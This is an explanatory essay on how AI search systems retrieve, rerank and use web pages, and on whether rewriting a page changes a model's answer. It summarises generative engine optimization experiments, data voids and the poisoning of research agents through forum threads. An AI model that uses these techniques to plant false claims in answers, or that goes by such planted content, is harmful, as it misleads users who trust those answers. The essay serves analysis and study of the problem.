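# Can web content persuade a language model, or only reach it through retrieval and ranking?

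## What would it mean for a text to persuade a language model?

Many chatbots and search engines, including ChatGPT when it searches the web, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, now answer a question by looking up web pages and composing a reply from them. Deep-research agents run dozens of searches and write a report with citations. Anyone who publishes on the web may therefore contribute to these answers, and a trade has grown up around doing so on purpose. Some people in that trade think a page matters only by being among the pages the system fetches, while others think the page's wording and evidence also change what the system concludes. Which of them is right affects where marketers should spend money, and how easily someone can get a false claim from a web page into answers that other people trust.

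### How a model comes to an answer

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible continuation is. It writes by choosing a continuation, adding it to the text and computing again. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a language model as a probability distribution over all strings of symbols from some alphabet. An answer is then a draw from that distribution, conditional on the preceding text.

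Training sets the probabilities. The developer runs the program over a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until it predicts that text well. Further training on human feedback makes it better at following instructions. The weights then stay fixed until the developer issues an update, so neither a user's question nor a web page that the model processes while answering changes them. A model's prior is what it would answer from its training alone, and how firmly.

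The context is all the text the model receives as input when it writes: the developer's standing instructions, the question, the conversation so far, and any documents the system has fetched. It is temporary, so a new conversation starts with a new context, unless the product copies something over from an earlier one.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds fetched documents to a language model's context before the model writes. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a typical pipeline with a store of documents, a retriever that finds the passages closest in meaning to the query, and a language model that writes from those passages. In an AI search system, the store is more or less the web. Exposure means that a text reaches the model's context.

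### Who holds which view

Clearscope, which sells search-marketing software, states the retrieval view most bluntly in an undated post, *How to Actually Influence AI Answers*. It argues that nobody outside the developer can edit a trained model, but many systems search the web before answering, and publishers can affect search results. Clearscope concludes that influence "occurs at the moment of retrieval," and advises publishers to find out which searches a system tends to run, write pages that match them, and compete to be among the candidate pages. The newsletter Growth Memo likewise tells its readers to work on the retrieval layer rather than the model's weights. The idea is about as old as the products themselves. In Search Engine Land's *LLM optimization*, written when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the business analyst Philip Ehring described the task as optimizing for a "hybrid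 metasearch engine" that summarizes its results.

Vendors' blogs are weak sources. Google's guidance to site owners carries more weight because Google runs the systems in question. In May 2026, Google (2026) announced a guide to appearing in its AI search features, promising to correct misconceptions about optimizing for them. Google says these features are "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems," so ordinary search engine optimization (SEO) still applies. It says site owners can ignore special text files for AI, splitting pages into small chunks, and rewriting content only for AI systems.

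Google's reason for that last point is that its systems understand synonyms and general meaning, so they can connect a searcher with a page that uses different words. This explains how pages are found, but Google does not claim that two pages with the same facts in different words will have the same effect on the answer once its model has both in context. The guide also forbids publishing masses of pages to manipulate "generative AI responses." This suggests that publishers might be able to manipulate the responses, though a flood of pages could do that through retrieval alone. The guide is the most authoritative source on retrieval, but it supports a weaker claim than the one practitioners often draw from it.

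*LLMs do not rank anything. So what are you optimizing for?* (Critchlow, 2026) reports a conversation between Will Critchlow, whose firm SearchPilot runs controlled tests of search optimization, and Britney Muller, who did adversarial testing on the early open model BLOOM. They argue that a model has no ranked list of sources inside it, since it only predicts continuations. They describe much of what people call "hacking ChatGPT" as an old search trick, in which someone finds a query with little competition, publishes a page that dominates it, and waits for the system to fetch it. But they also think that mentions of a brand in training data shape what a model produces when it does not search. Clearscope, by contrast, writes that influence does not happen during training.

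Researchers who work on generative engine optimization (GEO), the editing of web content so that AI search systems cite or recommend it more, take the other side. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the field in *GEO*. They argued that SEO methods do not carry over directly, because a language model understands text in a more nuanced way than keyword matching does. They had a language model rewrite pages in nine ways, such as making the tone more authoritative or adding quotations, and reported gains in visibility of up to 40%. They described most of these rewrites as raising a page's "persuasiveness or appeal to the generative engine" without adding content.

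Later work in the field keeps that premise. Yuan and Sun (2026), in *AgenticGEO*, describe GEO as "strategically manipulating source content." Like Clearscope, *From Experience to Skill* (2026) notes in its background discussion that a publisher cannot change the engine's parameters, but it draws a different conclusion, that editing the page is the publisher's only means of gaining both exposure and influence. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), who include Google and Google DeepMind staff, sort GEO edits by the cue each one targets. One of their seven cues is persuasion, meaning appeals intended to increase preference for a candidate. Others include query matching and apparent authority. They add that these labels describe only what an edit is meant to do, and that its effect must be tested separately.

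In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies published up to July 2026, Martinez (2026) concludes that much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are describing different stages of the system. The well-known 40% figure comes from a test bed in which five documents are already in the model's context, so it measures what happens to a page after retrieval, not whether an engine would have retrieved it. Practitioners who watch live products mostly see the retrieval stage. Both sides can be right about what they observe, but they still disagree about whether a page's wording has any effect after retrieval.

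### Four things people call persuasion

In the weakest sense of "persuade," a text persuades a model when the model makes the same claim in a single answer. For example, a page calls a certain camera the best for beginners, and the model's answer does too. This is easy to count, and it is what a marketer wants to know. But the model might have recommended the camera without the page, or it may be summarizing the page because the user asked it to.

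Researchers who study conflicting evidence use "persuade" in a different sense, to mean that a model with two or more sources in context sides with one of them. *MillStone* (2025) uses the word this way, in quotation marks, when it reviews experiments that compare pieces of evidence in pairs to find out which features models prefer. This preference is relative, so a model may side with a weak page because the other page is weaker.

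A stricter use requires that the text change an answer the model would have given unaided. Nguyen and colleagues define persuasion in this way and supply a measure for it. They ask a model a question and record the probability of each possible answer. Then they put a text in front of the question and record the probabilities again. Their targeted persuasion score is the distance from a chosen target answer before the text, minus the distance after it. In the simplest version the score reduces to a subtraction:

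score = P(target answer | text and question) − P(target answer | question)

In an example with invented numbers, a model gives "French" a probability of 0.01 as the official language of Brazil, and 0.60 after a sentence asserting that it is French. The score is the difference, 0.59. A score of 1 means the text raised the probability of the target answer from 0 to 1, and a negative score means the text lowered it.

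The subtraction also picks up partial effects. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, 500 official-language questions, each preceded by a false statement. In some cases the score was high even though the model's top answer stayed the same, because the statement had shifted a lot of probability but not quite enough to change the answer. Counting only changed answers would have missed this. Whether a model should give way to such a statement depends on the task. It should follow the text when summarizing a news story, but draw on what it learned in training when criticizing the same story.

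In the strongest sense, persuading a model means changing it lastingly, so that it makes the claim to other people in other conversations without the text present. That requires changing the weights, which takes training. A long-lived effect within one session is different. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), researchers tried to persuade AI agents to take a stance on a controversial claim, then checked whether the stance survived eight unrelated exchanges. For the GPT and Mistral models, every persuasion tactic raised the share of stance changes that persisted. For the Llama model, the share was already highest with no tactic. The weights did not change during these experiments, so the next user would get the original model.

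### Belief in a working sense

"Persuade" suggests that there is a belief to change, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Keeling and Street (*On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, 2024) find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but call the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that current experimental techniques would measure such states correctly even if they exist. Here, "belief" means a disposition to give and use the same answer across phrasings and tasks. This behavioural definition does not require inner experience, so we can study whether text influences a model without settling the philosophical disagreement.

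*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether anything in nine models fits even this modest notion. The study used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment scored higher. For each case, Smolin and Wilder gave the model 16 different requests. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some whether to take a bet at stated odds. They then fitted a statistical model that assumes a single hidden number between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 responses to a case, and checked whether the number inferred from some responses predicted the others.

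It did for the most capable models, predicting the order of held-out responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would manage 50%. Small models did much worse. They also showed framing effects, and often required more confidence before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open, and they tested only one-off decisions about yes-or-no unknowns. Still, their result makes the working sense of belief usable for strong current models, and it gives a way to distinguish such a belief from parroting. If a page gets a model to repeat that a supplement is safe, one can ask the model in the same context whether to recommend it to a pregnant patient, or at what odds to bet on a clinical trial. A belief in the working sense should affect those answers too.

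Smolin and Wilder also distinguish the model, a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights plus a particular text in the context. Instances of one model tend to agree, but not fully. When two of the models reasoned aloud about a case before giving a probability, about half of the variation in their answers to that case depended on which reasoning they happened to produce. A web page that an AI search system fetches can change what an instance believes without changing the model's weights.

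### Splitting the probability

These distinctions fit into one line of arithmetic. Fix a question and a system. Let M be the event that the answer makes the claim, and E the event of exposure, that the text reaches the model's context. Then

P(M) = P(E) · P(M|E) + P(not E) · P(M|not E)

Let M be the event that the model makes a claim, and E the event that it has the text in front of it. Then P(M) = P(M|E)P(E) + P(M|not E)P(not E), where the bar means "given." This is a theorem of probability, so it holds whatever the facts about AI turn out to be, and it is useful for sorting the evidence. Work on retrieval and ranking changes P(E). Persuasion, whether by wording or by evidence, changes P(M|E). Training changes P(M|not E), the chance that the model makes the claim without having the text in front of it.

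Published versions differ in what they leave out. Zhang and colleagues, studying poisoned research agents, use only the first product because they saw no mention of the planted item without exposure. Martinez, who studies citations, splits exposure into two steps: whether the system runs a search, and whether it then retrieves the page. In one configuration Martinez reports, ChatGPT ran no web search in 57.8% of repeated trials, so in those trials it could rely only on what it had learned in training.

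The difference between P(M|E) and P(M|not E), with the question held fixed, measures persuasion in the strict sense. A high P(M|E) is not enough, because if the model makes the claim 90% of the time with or without the page, the page has had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues measure something close to this difference. The comparison is messier in a live system than in their experiments, because when one page drops out of the context, another usually takes its place.

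The three terms are not independent. A retriever also matches a page's wording against the query, so rewriting the page can change both P(E) and P(M|E), possibly in opposite directions. Training can affect both how readily a page changes a model's answer and what the model answers without one.

### The retrieval-only thesis as a testable claim

The weak form of the retrieval view is that, leaving training aside, a page that never reaches the context cannot affect the answer. Hardly anyone would dispute that. The strong form, which is the one worth testing, is that when the asserted facts are held fixed, wording changes P(E) but not P(M|E). None of the practitioners above states it this sharply, but advice to work on retrieval and ignore phrasing depends on something like it being true.

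To test whether a text can persuade a language model, a researcher can write two versions of a page that assert the same facts in different words. The researcher puts each version in turn into the context, with the same question and the same other passages in the same order. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, the researcher samples many answers for each version and compares how often the page's claim appears. If web content can reach the model only through retrieval and ranking, the two rates will differ only by chance. If they differ reliably, that thesis is false for that model and that kind of question, and the remaining questions are how large the difference is and how widely it holds.

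It is hard to change a text's wording while holding its facts fixed. Wen and colleagues separate a page's surface form from its information content, and point out that making a sentence more confident may change both, if the new phrasing also makes a stronger factual claim. Aggarwal and colleagues apply the distinction more loosely, counting six of their nine rewrites as changes of presentation even though one of the six replaces qualitative discussion with statistics, which adds new facts or falsehoods. A gain from adding statistics shows that content can move P(M|E), but it does not refute the strong thesis, which concerns wording alone.

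How much any of this matters in practice depends on where a page starts. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | P(E) | P(M\|E) | P(M\|not E) | P(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Perfect persuasion | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Five times the exposure | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| More persuasive, but harder to retrieve | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Starting point plus a small training effect | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.085 |
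| Page that is nearly always retrieved | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Same page, five times as persuasive | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |

Without a training effect, P(M) can never exceed P(E), so the best possible rewrite raises the claim from 4% of answers to 10%. Increasing exposure fivefold raises it to 20% without any improvement to the text. The practitioners' advice is sound on this point, and would be even if wording had a large effect after retrieval. The small training effect more than doubles the starting 4%, because it acts on the 90% of answers in which the page plays no part.

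The advice is the opposite for the last two rows. When a system already fetches a page for nearly every question on a topic, more exposure can add almost nothing, and nearly all the possible gain comes from how the text affects the model once it is in context. A popular forum thread that anyone can comment on may be such a page, which is why Zhang and colleagues targeted such threads.

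## How does an AI search system choose the pages its model reads?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should I repair or replace my dripping kitchen tap?" Before the model writes its answer, several steps determine P(E), the chance that a given page reaches the model. Companies publish only outlines of these steps, but the general design is well known from research on retrieval, and outsiders have measured what the products cite.

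### Whether to search at all

Perplexity's Sonar searches the web for every question, while ChatGPT can answer from training alone. Google always runs an ordinary search, but only sometimes shows an AI Overview above the results. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the company designed overviews to appear where they add something to those results.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI search systems in September 2025. One was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with search as an optional tool. When asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, it ran no searches and got every answer right. It did worse on news: when asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it replied that he was alive.

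Later ChatGPT models also leave many answers without sources. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) ran 16 prompts about a decision parents face through gpt-5.3-chat-latest, ten times each, in May 2026. Web search was available, but four of the prompts never produced a citation. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) repeated prompts on four engines in March 2026, and only 42.2% of ChatGPT's runs returned a citation. Martinez reports that 57.8% of ChatGPT trials involved no search, but that figure is the remainder of the 42.2%, so it counts answers without citations. Some of those answers may have involved a search, since *From Prompt to Recommendation* warns that a model can search and then cite nothing.

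How often Google shows an AI Overview depends heavily on the query. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found overviews on 51.5% of a representative sample of 5,000 real queries in December 2025. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from their samples, because half of the trending queries were about sports. A page's author has almost no control over whether an overview appears, beyond choosing topics that people ask about in full sentences or that are too recent for a model to have learned.

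### One question, several searches

The system rarely searches for the user's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into "one or more targeted queries" and sends them to search providers. For business and education accounts, OpenAI names Bing as a recipient. Google calls its version query fan-out. Nikola Todorovic of Google, as reported by Search Engine Journal, says the system splits a complex query into parallel sub-queries, retrieves results for each and combines them into one answer. The question about the tap might become eight queries, including "dripping tap repair," "cost of replacing a kitchen tap" and "how long do kitchen taps last."

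This favours pages that are moderately relevant to all of the searches. Say a general guide to kitchen taps has a 15% chance of retrieval in each of eight searches, and the searches are independent. It misses all eight with probability 0.85⁸, about 0.27, so its chance of at least one retrieval is

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73

A specialist page on tap washers has a 70% chance in one search and none in the other seven. It ends up slightly behind, at 0.70, even though it is by far the best result for that one search.

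Real searches are correlated, which shrinks the guide's advantage. The sub-queries share words and go to the same search engine, so a page that does badly in one will probably do badly in the rest. If all eight searches succeeded or failed together, the guide's chance would stay at 15%. For an intermediate case, suppose the guide has a 30% chance per search on half of all questions and no chance on the other half. The average chance per search is still 15%, but the chance of at least one retrieval is ½ × (1 − 0.7⁸), or about 47%.

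Web authors cannot see the rewritten searches, but they can guess at them and cover related questions on one page. Small changes to the user's query can also change the sources. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's," and scored the overlap between the sources before and after from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists), giving more weight to the top positions. AI Overviews scored 0.49, compared with 0.69 for two runs of an unchanged query. Ordinary Google results changed less, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.86.

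### Keyword scoring and dense retrieval

A search can only return pages that the engine has indexed and is allowed to use. Site owners have the most direct control over this step, at least if they want to stay out. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC and Reuters, that Google Search and AI Overviews both cited but Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, the crawler setting that governs use in Gemini. Google has also begun testing a switch, announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that removes a site from its AI search features without changing its ordinary ranking.

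The engine then scores the eligible passages against each search. The classic method is keyword scoring, and its standard formula is BM25:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) ]

The sum runs over the words t in the query q. The count f(t, d) is how often the word occurs in passage d, |d| is the passage's length in words, and L is the average length in the collection. The constants k₁ and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

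IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

Here N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word.

Take the search "dripping tap repair" and two passages:

- A: "The film opens on a dripping tap, and the tap returns in its final scene."
- B: "A leaking faucet usually needs a new washer; shut off the water before the repair."

In a collection of 1,000 passages where 10 contain "dripping," 50 contain "tap" and 200 contain "repair," the three IDF weights are 4.56, 2.99 and 1.61. Both passages have 15 words. If that is also the average length, the rest of the formula multiplies a word's weight by 1 if the word occurs once and by 1.375 if it occurs twice. Passage A scores 4.56 + 1.375 × 2.99, or about 8.66. Passage B shares only "repair" with the search and scores 1.61. Keyword scoring therefore ranks the passage about a film well above the plumbing advice.

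Dense retrieval compares meanings instead of words. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and does the same for the query when it arrives. Developers train the encoder on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that a question and a good answer get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system then scores each passage by comparing its vector with the query's. It uses either the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results, or the cosine of the angle between them, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

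Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but each vector in this example has two invented ones. The query is (4, 1), passage A is (1, 3) and passage B is (3, 1). The query's dot product is 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7 with A and 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13 with B.

| Passage | BM25 | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, about a film | 8.66 | 7 | 0.54 |
| B, about plumbing | 1.61 | 13 | 0.997 |

Dense retrieval can find pages that use different words from the query, because a trained encoder places "leaking faucet" close to "dripping tap." It can be worse than BM25, a keyword-ranking formula, at matching exact strings such as part numbers, so many systems run both and merge the results.

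An author can raise a passage's BM25 score by using searchers' own words, but repeating them has a limited effect. The factor for repetition can never exceed k₁ + 1, here 2.2, so a hundred mentions of "tap" cannot add much more than twice as much to the score as one, and BM25 also penalises the added length. Exact words matter less under dense retrieval, which fits Google's advice that site owners need not write in a special way for AI. Form still has some effect, though, and *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which dense retrievers favoured short, superficial documents.

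### Passages and rerankers

Web pages are often too long to use whole, so systems commonly split them into passages of a few hundred words or take short snippets. A warning at the bottom of a page may then never reach the model, even if the claim it qualifies does. Authors can guard against this by keeping a claim and its conditions together.

The first search has to be fast because it covers a huge collection. It typically returns tens or hundreds of candidates, which a reranker then reorders. An encoder computes each passage's vector before anyone asks a question, while a typical reranker takes the question and passage together as one input and scores how well the passage answers the question. Reranking this way is more accurate but too slow for the whole web.

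The reranker may be a language model. Developers can prompt it to grade each passage separately, pick the better of two, or put a whole list in order. They can also train a smaller model on such judgments. In *Don't Be Misled by Style* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that most rerankers learn from well-edited text and can respond to a passage's style instead of the knowledge in it. They trained a new reranker using a language model's labels of whether each passage made an answer more or less correct. They report that this reranker improved several models' answers on text of mixed styles.

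Rerankers make the two sides of the dispute harder to separate. Reranking formally belongs to P(E), because it happens before the answering model has the page in context, but by then a language model has already processed the page's sentences and scored their usefulness. A reranker trained on labels like these selects passages partly for their likely effect on another model's answer. If confident phrasing raises a page's rank at this step, the claim that "it's all ranking" would be true, even though the wording had swayed a model. However, a reranker usually estimates relevance, and a passage can be highly relevant and false.

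In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) found signs of such selection in Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool. They submitted 10,000 queries three times each and compared the comments that appeared in the answers with others from the same threads. Comments that were already prominent were much more likely to appear, as were formal comments and ones that told the reader what to do. Comments about personal experience were less likely to appear. These are correlations, and formal comments may simply contain more usable advice. It is also hard to tell from outside how much of the selection happened before the answering model received the text.

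Rewriting a page can hurt it at these earlier steps. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test bed with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries that includes retrieval and reranking. Optimizing only the body text of pages reduced their presence in the top 20 results by about 9%, their presence in the top 10 after reranking by 16%, and their final citations by 6%. If all three are changes relative to the unedited pages, and citations came from that top 10, the edited pages that reached the top 10 were cited about 12% more often (0.94 / 0.84). The edits would then have lowered P(E) while making the pages more effective in context.

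Finally, the system adds the highest-ranked passages to the model's context until it reaches a limit on number or length. A passage's position in the context can affect how much the model uses it. Kirsten and colleagues found that products drew on different numbers of pages per query, averaging 14 for Sonar, 9 for AI Overviews and 4 for a version of GPT-4o that always searched.

### Writing and citing

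The same sources can produce different answers. In *Ask Again* (2026), answers listed different items even when they shared both their sources and the search query behind them. But Goyal and colleagues traced most of the variation between repeated Reddit Answers runs to retrieval, and Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews with more similar sources tended to have more similar text, with a correlation of 0.62. The remaining variation is not evidence that wording persuades models, because random sampling while the model writes would also produce it.

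Citations are an imperfect record of what the model had in context. A page can influence an answer without being cited, and a cited page may not contain the claim beside it. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews against the cited pages and found no adequate support for 11.0%. They could not download social media and video pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim they might have, the figure would be about 5.3%. Citation counts, including those in the audits that compare AI search with ordinary search, are therefore only an indirect measure of which pages reached the model.

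### Which sources the systems use

Several audits show that AI search does not simply summarize the first page of Google, so ordinary SEO alone does not determine which pages the model reads. The audits measure the overlap between AI search sources and Google results in different ways, which makes their findings look further apart than they are. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers medical questions, and the other audits in the table cover many topics.

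| Audit | Sample and date | Overlap with ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | 4,706 queries, September 2025 | 47% of AI Overview domains in the top 10; 73% in the top 100 |
| Grossman and colleagues | 11,500 queries, 7–8 December 2025 | Page overlap of 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Huang and colleagues | 11,000 queries, published March 2026 | 68% overlap in the 100 most-cited domains for AI Overviews; 25% for GPT-4o-mini with search |
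| Xu and colleagues | 7,583 AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | 48.0% of AI Overview domains in the top 10; 70.2% on the full first page |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | 31,688 question–page pairs, published October 2026 | AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the top-5 results |

The two audits that checked AI Overview domains against the top 10 found similar overlaps, 47% and 48%, although they ran half a year apart on different queries. Grossman and colleagues measured page overlap with a Jaccard score, which is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of nine pages with three in common would score 0.20. Their page overlap is lower than the domain figures partly because two systems can cite different pages of the same site. The score has a practical ceiling, since two simultaneous runs of the same AI Overview query reached only 0.66.

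Xu and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews select sources by a mechanism distinct from Google's ranking. Fan-out could also explain the low overlap between those sources and the search results. A page on washer prices may not rank for the question about the tap but may rank first for one of its sub-queries, and the auditors saw only the results for the original query. The low overlap is therefore compatible with Google's claim that these features use its core ranking systems. An author may need to rank well for sub-queries that no user typed.

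GPT-4o-mini's figure may be low partly because it uses a different search provider. Grossman and colleagues found that, on 100 queries, ordinary Google and Bing results overlapped less with each other than ordinary Google results did with either of Google's AI systems. Search engines also differ in how concentrated their citations are. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that, in Chinese-language overviews, one site accounted for 27.1% of all sources displayed on Baidu, while the most frequent site on Google accounted for 6.6%.

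Forums and social media, where anyone can plant a claim, supply a smaller share of AI search citations than their reputation suggests. In the sample of Xu and colleagues, user-generated platforms made up 14.2% of AI Overview citations, against 49.9% of links on the ordinary first page. Most of that 14.2% came from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and Reddit supplied only 0.87% of citations. Huang and colleagues put the share for social media and forums at 8.5% in AI Overviews, 13.4% in ordinary results and 0.1% for GPT-4o-mini with search. The share varies widely by topic. Xu and colleagues found that user-generated pages made up 25.9% of citations for shopping queries and 10.7% for health, though both samples were small. Even when the average share is low, individual forum threads can appear repeatedly across a research agent's many searches.

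The audits disagree about whether AI search favours popular sites and whether it favours credible ones. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries. They found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary search to the 1,000 most visited sites, and also to sources of low credibility. Grossman and colleagues found slightly fewer links to the top 1,000 sites than in ordinary search (36.5% against 37.8%). Xu and colleagues scored AI Overview sources as more credible than the whole first page of results, but slightly less credible than its first three links. The choice of comparison evidently explains some of the disagreement, because the lower part of a Google results page contains a lot of social media. The evidence does not support a general claim that AI search links to better or worse sources than ordinary Google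 search.

### Data voids

All of these steps rank pages against other pages, so a weak page can come first if it has no competition. A data void is a query for which few or no reliable pages exist, so a search is likely to return whatever there is. Breaking news, new product names and obscure technical terms all create data voids. Someone can also create one by coining a phrase, publishing the only page about it and getting people to search for it. This is a version of the old search trick that Critchlow and Muller describe.

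The scoring methods make this easy. In the collection of 1,000 passages above, a word that appears in only one passage has an IDF of 6.5, higher than that of any word in the search about the tap. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, dense retrieval always returns the nearest vectors, however far away they are. Fan-out may add more voids, because a well-covered question can produce a narrow sub-query that hardly anyone has written about.

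A void can also occur within a popular subject. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" and recorded an AI Overview that named Paul the winner. The overview cited several sources about the match, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported that answer. Many pages covered the fight, but since it had not happened yet, none could offer a correct answer to compete with the post. Google may already limit this risk by showing fewer overviews on new topics. In the same study, overviews appeared for 4.8% of queries that had begun trending within the past five days and 12.7% of older ones.

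## Does rewriting a page change how the model treats it once it is retrieved?

Several research groups have rewritten one retrieved page while keeping the others fixed, and their results seem to conflict. In the best-known experiment, rewriting produced gains of up to 40%, while in a larger one almost no rewrite helped. The two experiments differed in what they measured, which models they used and how good their rewriters were.

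### The first experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, a question and the text of the top five Google results, and asked for an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again. They repeated this for 1,000 test questions and nine kinds of rewrite. Each kind either added statistics, keywords, citations, quotations, rare words or technical terms, or made the text simpler, more fluent or more authoritative in tone.

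Their main measure is the page's share of the answer. Word share is the number of words in sentences that cite the page, divided by the number of words in the whole answer. If a sentence cites two pages, each gets half. A position-adjusted version gives less weight to later sentences:

weight of a sentence = e^(−position / number of sentences)

In a five-sentence answer, the weights fall from 0.82 for the first sentence to 0.37 for the last. Aggarwal and colleagues then rescaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100%, so an average page scores about 20%.

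Without any edits, the chosen page had a position-adjusted share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. The share was 25.2% with added statistics, 24.7% with better fluency and 24.6% with added citations. Keyword stuffing, an old search trick, lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, a commercial product, adding quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

A persuasive tone had little effect. The authoritative rewrite reached a share of only 21.3%, and Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that models were already somewhat robust to such changes. The strongest edits added material. In one example, on whether robots should replace human workers, the rewriting model inserted a "staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement." A site that used this method without checking the output could publish false figures. The fluency edit is more interesting for the dispute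 about wording, because it raised the share by 28% even though it is supposed to leave the content unchanged.

### A larger test finds almost no gains

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same rewrites on product recommendation (Amazon goods, video games and books) and question answering (web questions, news and debates), using 1,921 queries and more than 16,000 documents. For each query, the model had at most about ten documents in context and had to cite them in its answer.

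They measured citation order, meaning how early the answer first cites a page compared with the other pages. A page that moves from fourth to second after a rewrite gains two places. They added two rewrites of their own. One combined several of the earlier edits, and the other put a short structured summary at the top of the page, in the style of the special text files for AI that Google tells site owners to ignore.

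With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, only three combinations of rewrite and domain produced a statistically significant gain. The summary gained 0.36 places for retail goods and 0.24 for games, and the combined rewrite gained 0.18 for retail goods. No rewrite produced a significant gain for question answering, or for any task with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Puerto and colleagues count 54 combinations, but their results table lists 60 (ten rewrites in six domains).

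When the summary was added to a retail listing, the listing kept its place in 61.0% of cases, rose in 26.2% and fell in 12.8%. The averages don't show these individual changes.

Puerto and colleagues also tested only for gains, so their count of significant results leaves out losses, some of which were large. On GPT-4o-mini, adding statistics moved a page down 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates. Assuming one rewritten page per query, the spread of results they report puts those losses more than five standard errors from zero, so chance is a very poor explanation. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, all ten rewrites moved retail listings down, by between 0.29 and 0.82 places. Because the set of retrieved pages never changed, these losses are evidence that a page's text affects the model after retrieval, although a marketer can reasonably conclude that the edits do not work.

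### Why the measures disagree

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier experiment to the different measures used. They argue that a model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier. For example, in a hypothetical answer of five equally long sentences, page A might support the first sentence, page B the next two and page C the last two. Page A would then be cited first but support the least text.

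| Page | Word share | Position-adjusted share | Citation order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 28.7% | 1st |
| B | 40% | 42.7% | 2nd |
| C | 40% | 28.6% | 3rd |

Page C has twice page A's word share and almost the same position-adjusted share, but it is cited last. If an edit to page C led the model to add a sixth sentence citing it at the end of the answer, page C's word share would rise, but it would still be cited third.

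Puerto and colleagues also say that the position-adjusted scores in Aggarwal and colleagues' earlier paper confirm their result, because those scores are generally lower than the plain word shares. This is hard to accept, because the adjusted scores are slightly lower for the unedited page too, and the relative gain from quotations is nearly the same on both measures (41% and 43%). The earlier paper also reports a score for position alone, which quotations raised from 19.3% to 27.3%. That score doesn't settle the question either, because a page can probably raise it by being cited more often, not only by being cited earlier.

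Studies that used the same model as Puerto and colleagues but counted words give better evidence that the choice of measure matters. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare the pages that got the largest and smallest shares of many answers, explain the differences, and merge its explanations into a list of rules. A strong model then rewrote pages to follow the rules. On research questions with five pages in context, this raised a page's word share from 19.6% to 35.1% on GPT-4o-mini, from 20.1% to 42.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (a small Google model), and from 20.1% to 30.5% on Claude 3 Haiku. *IF-GEO* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini to implement all the methods it compared, reports a gain of about 11 percentage points for its own method.

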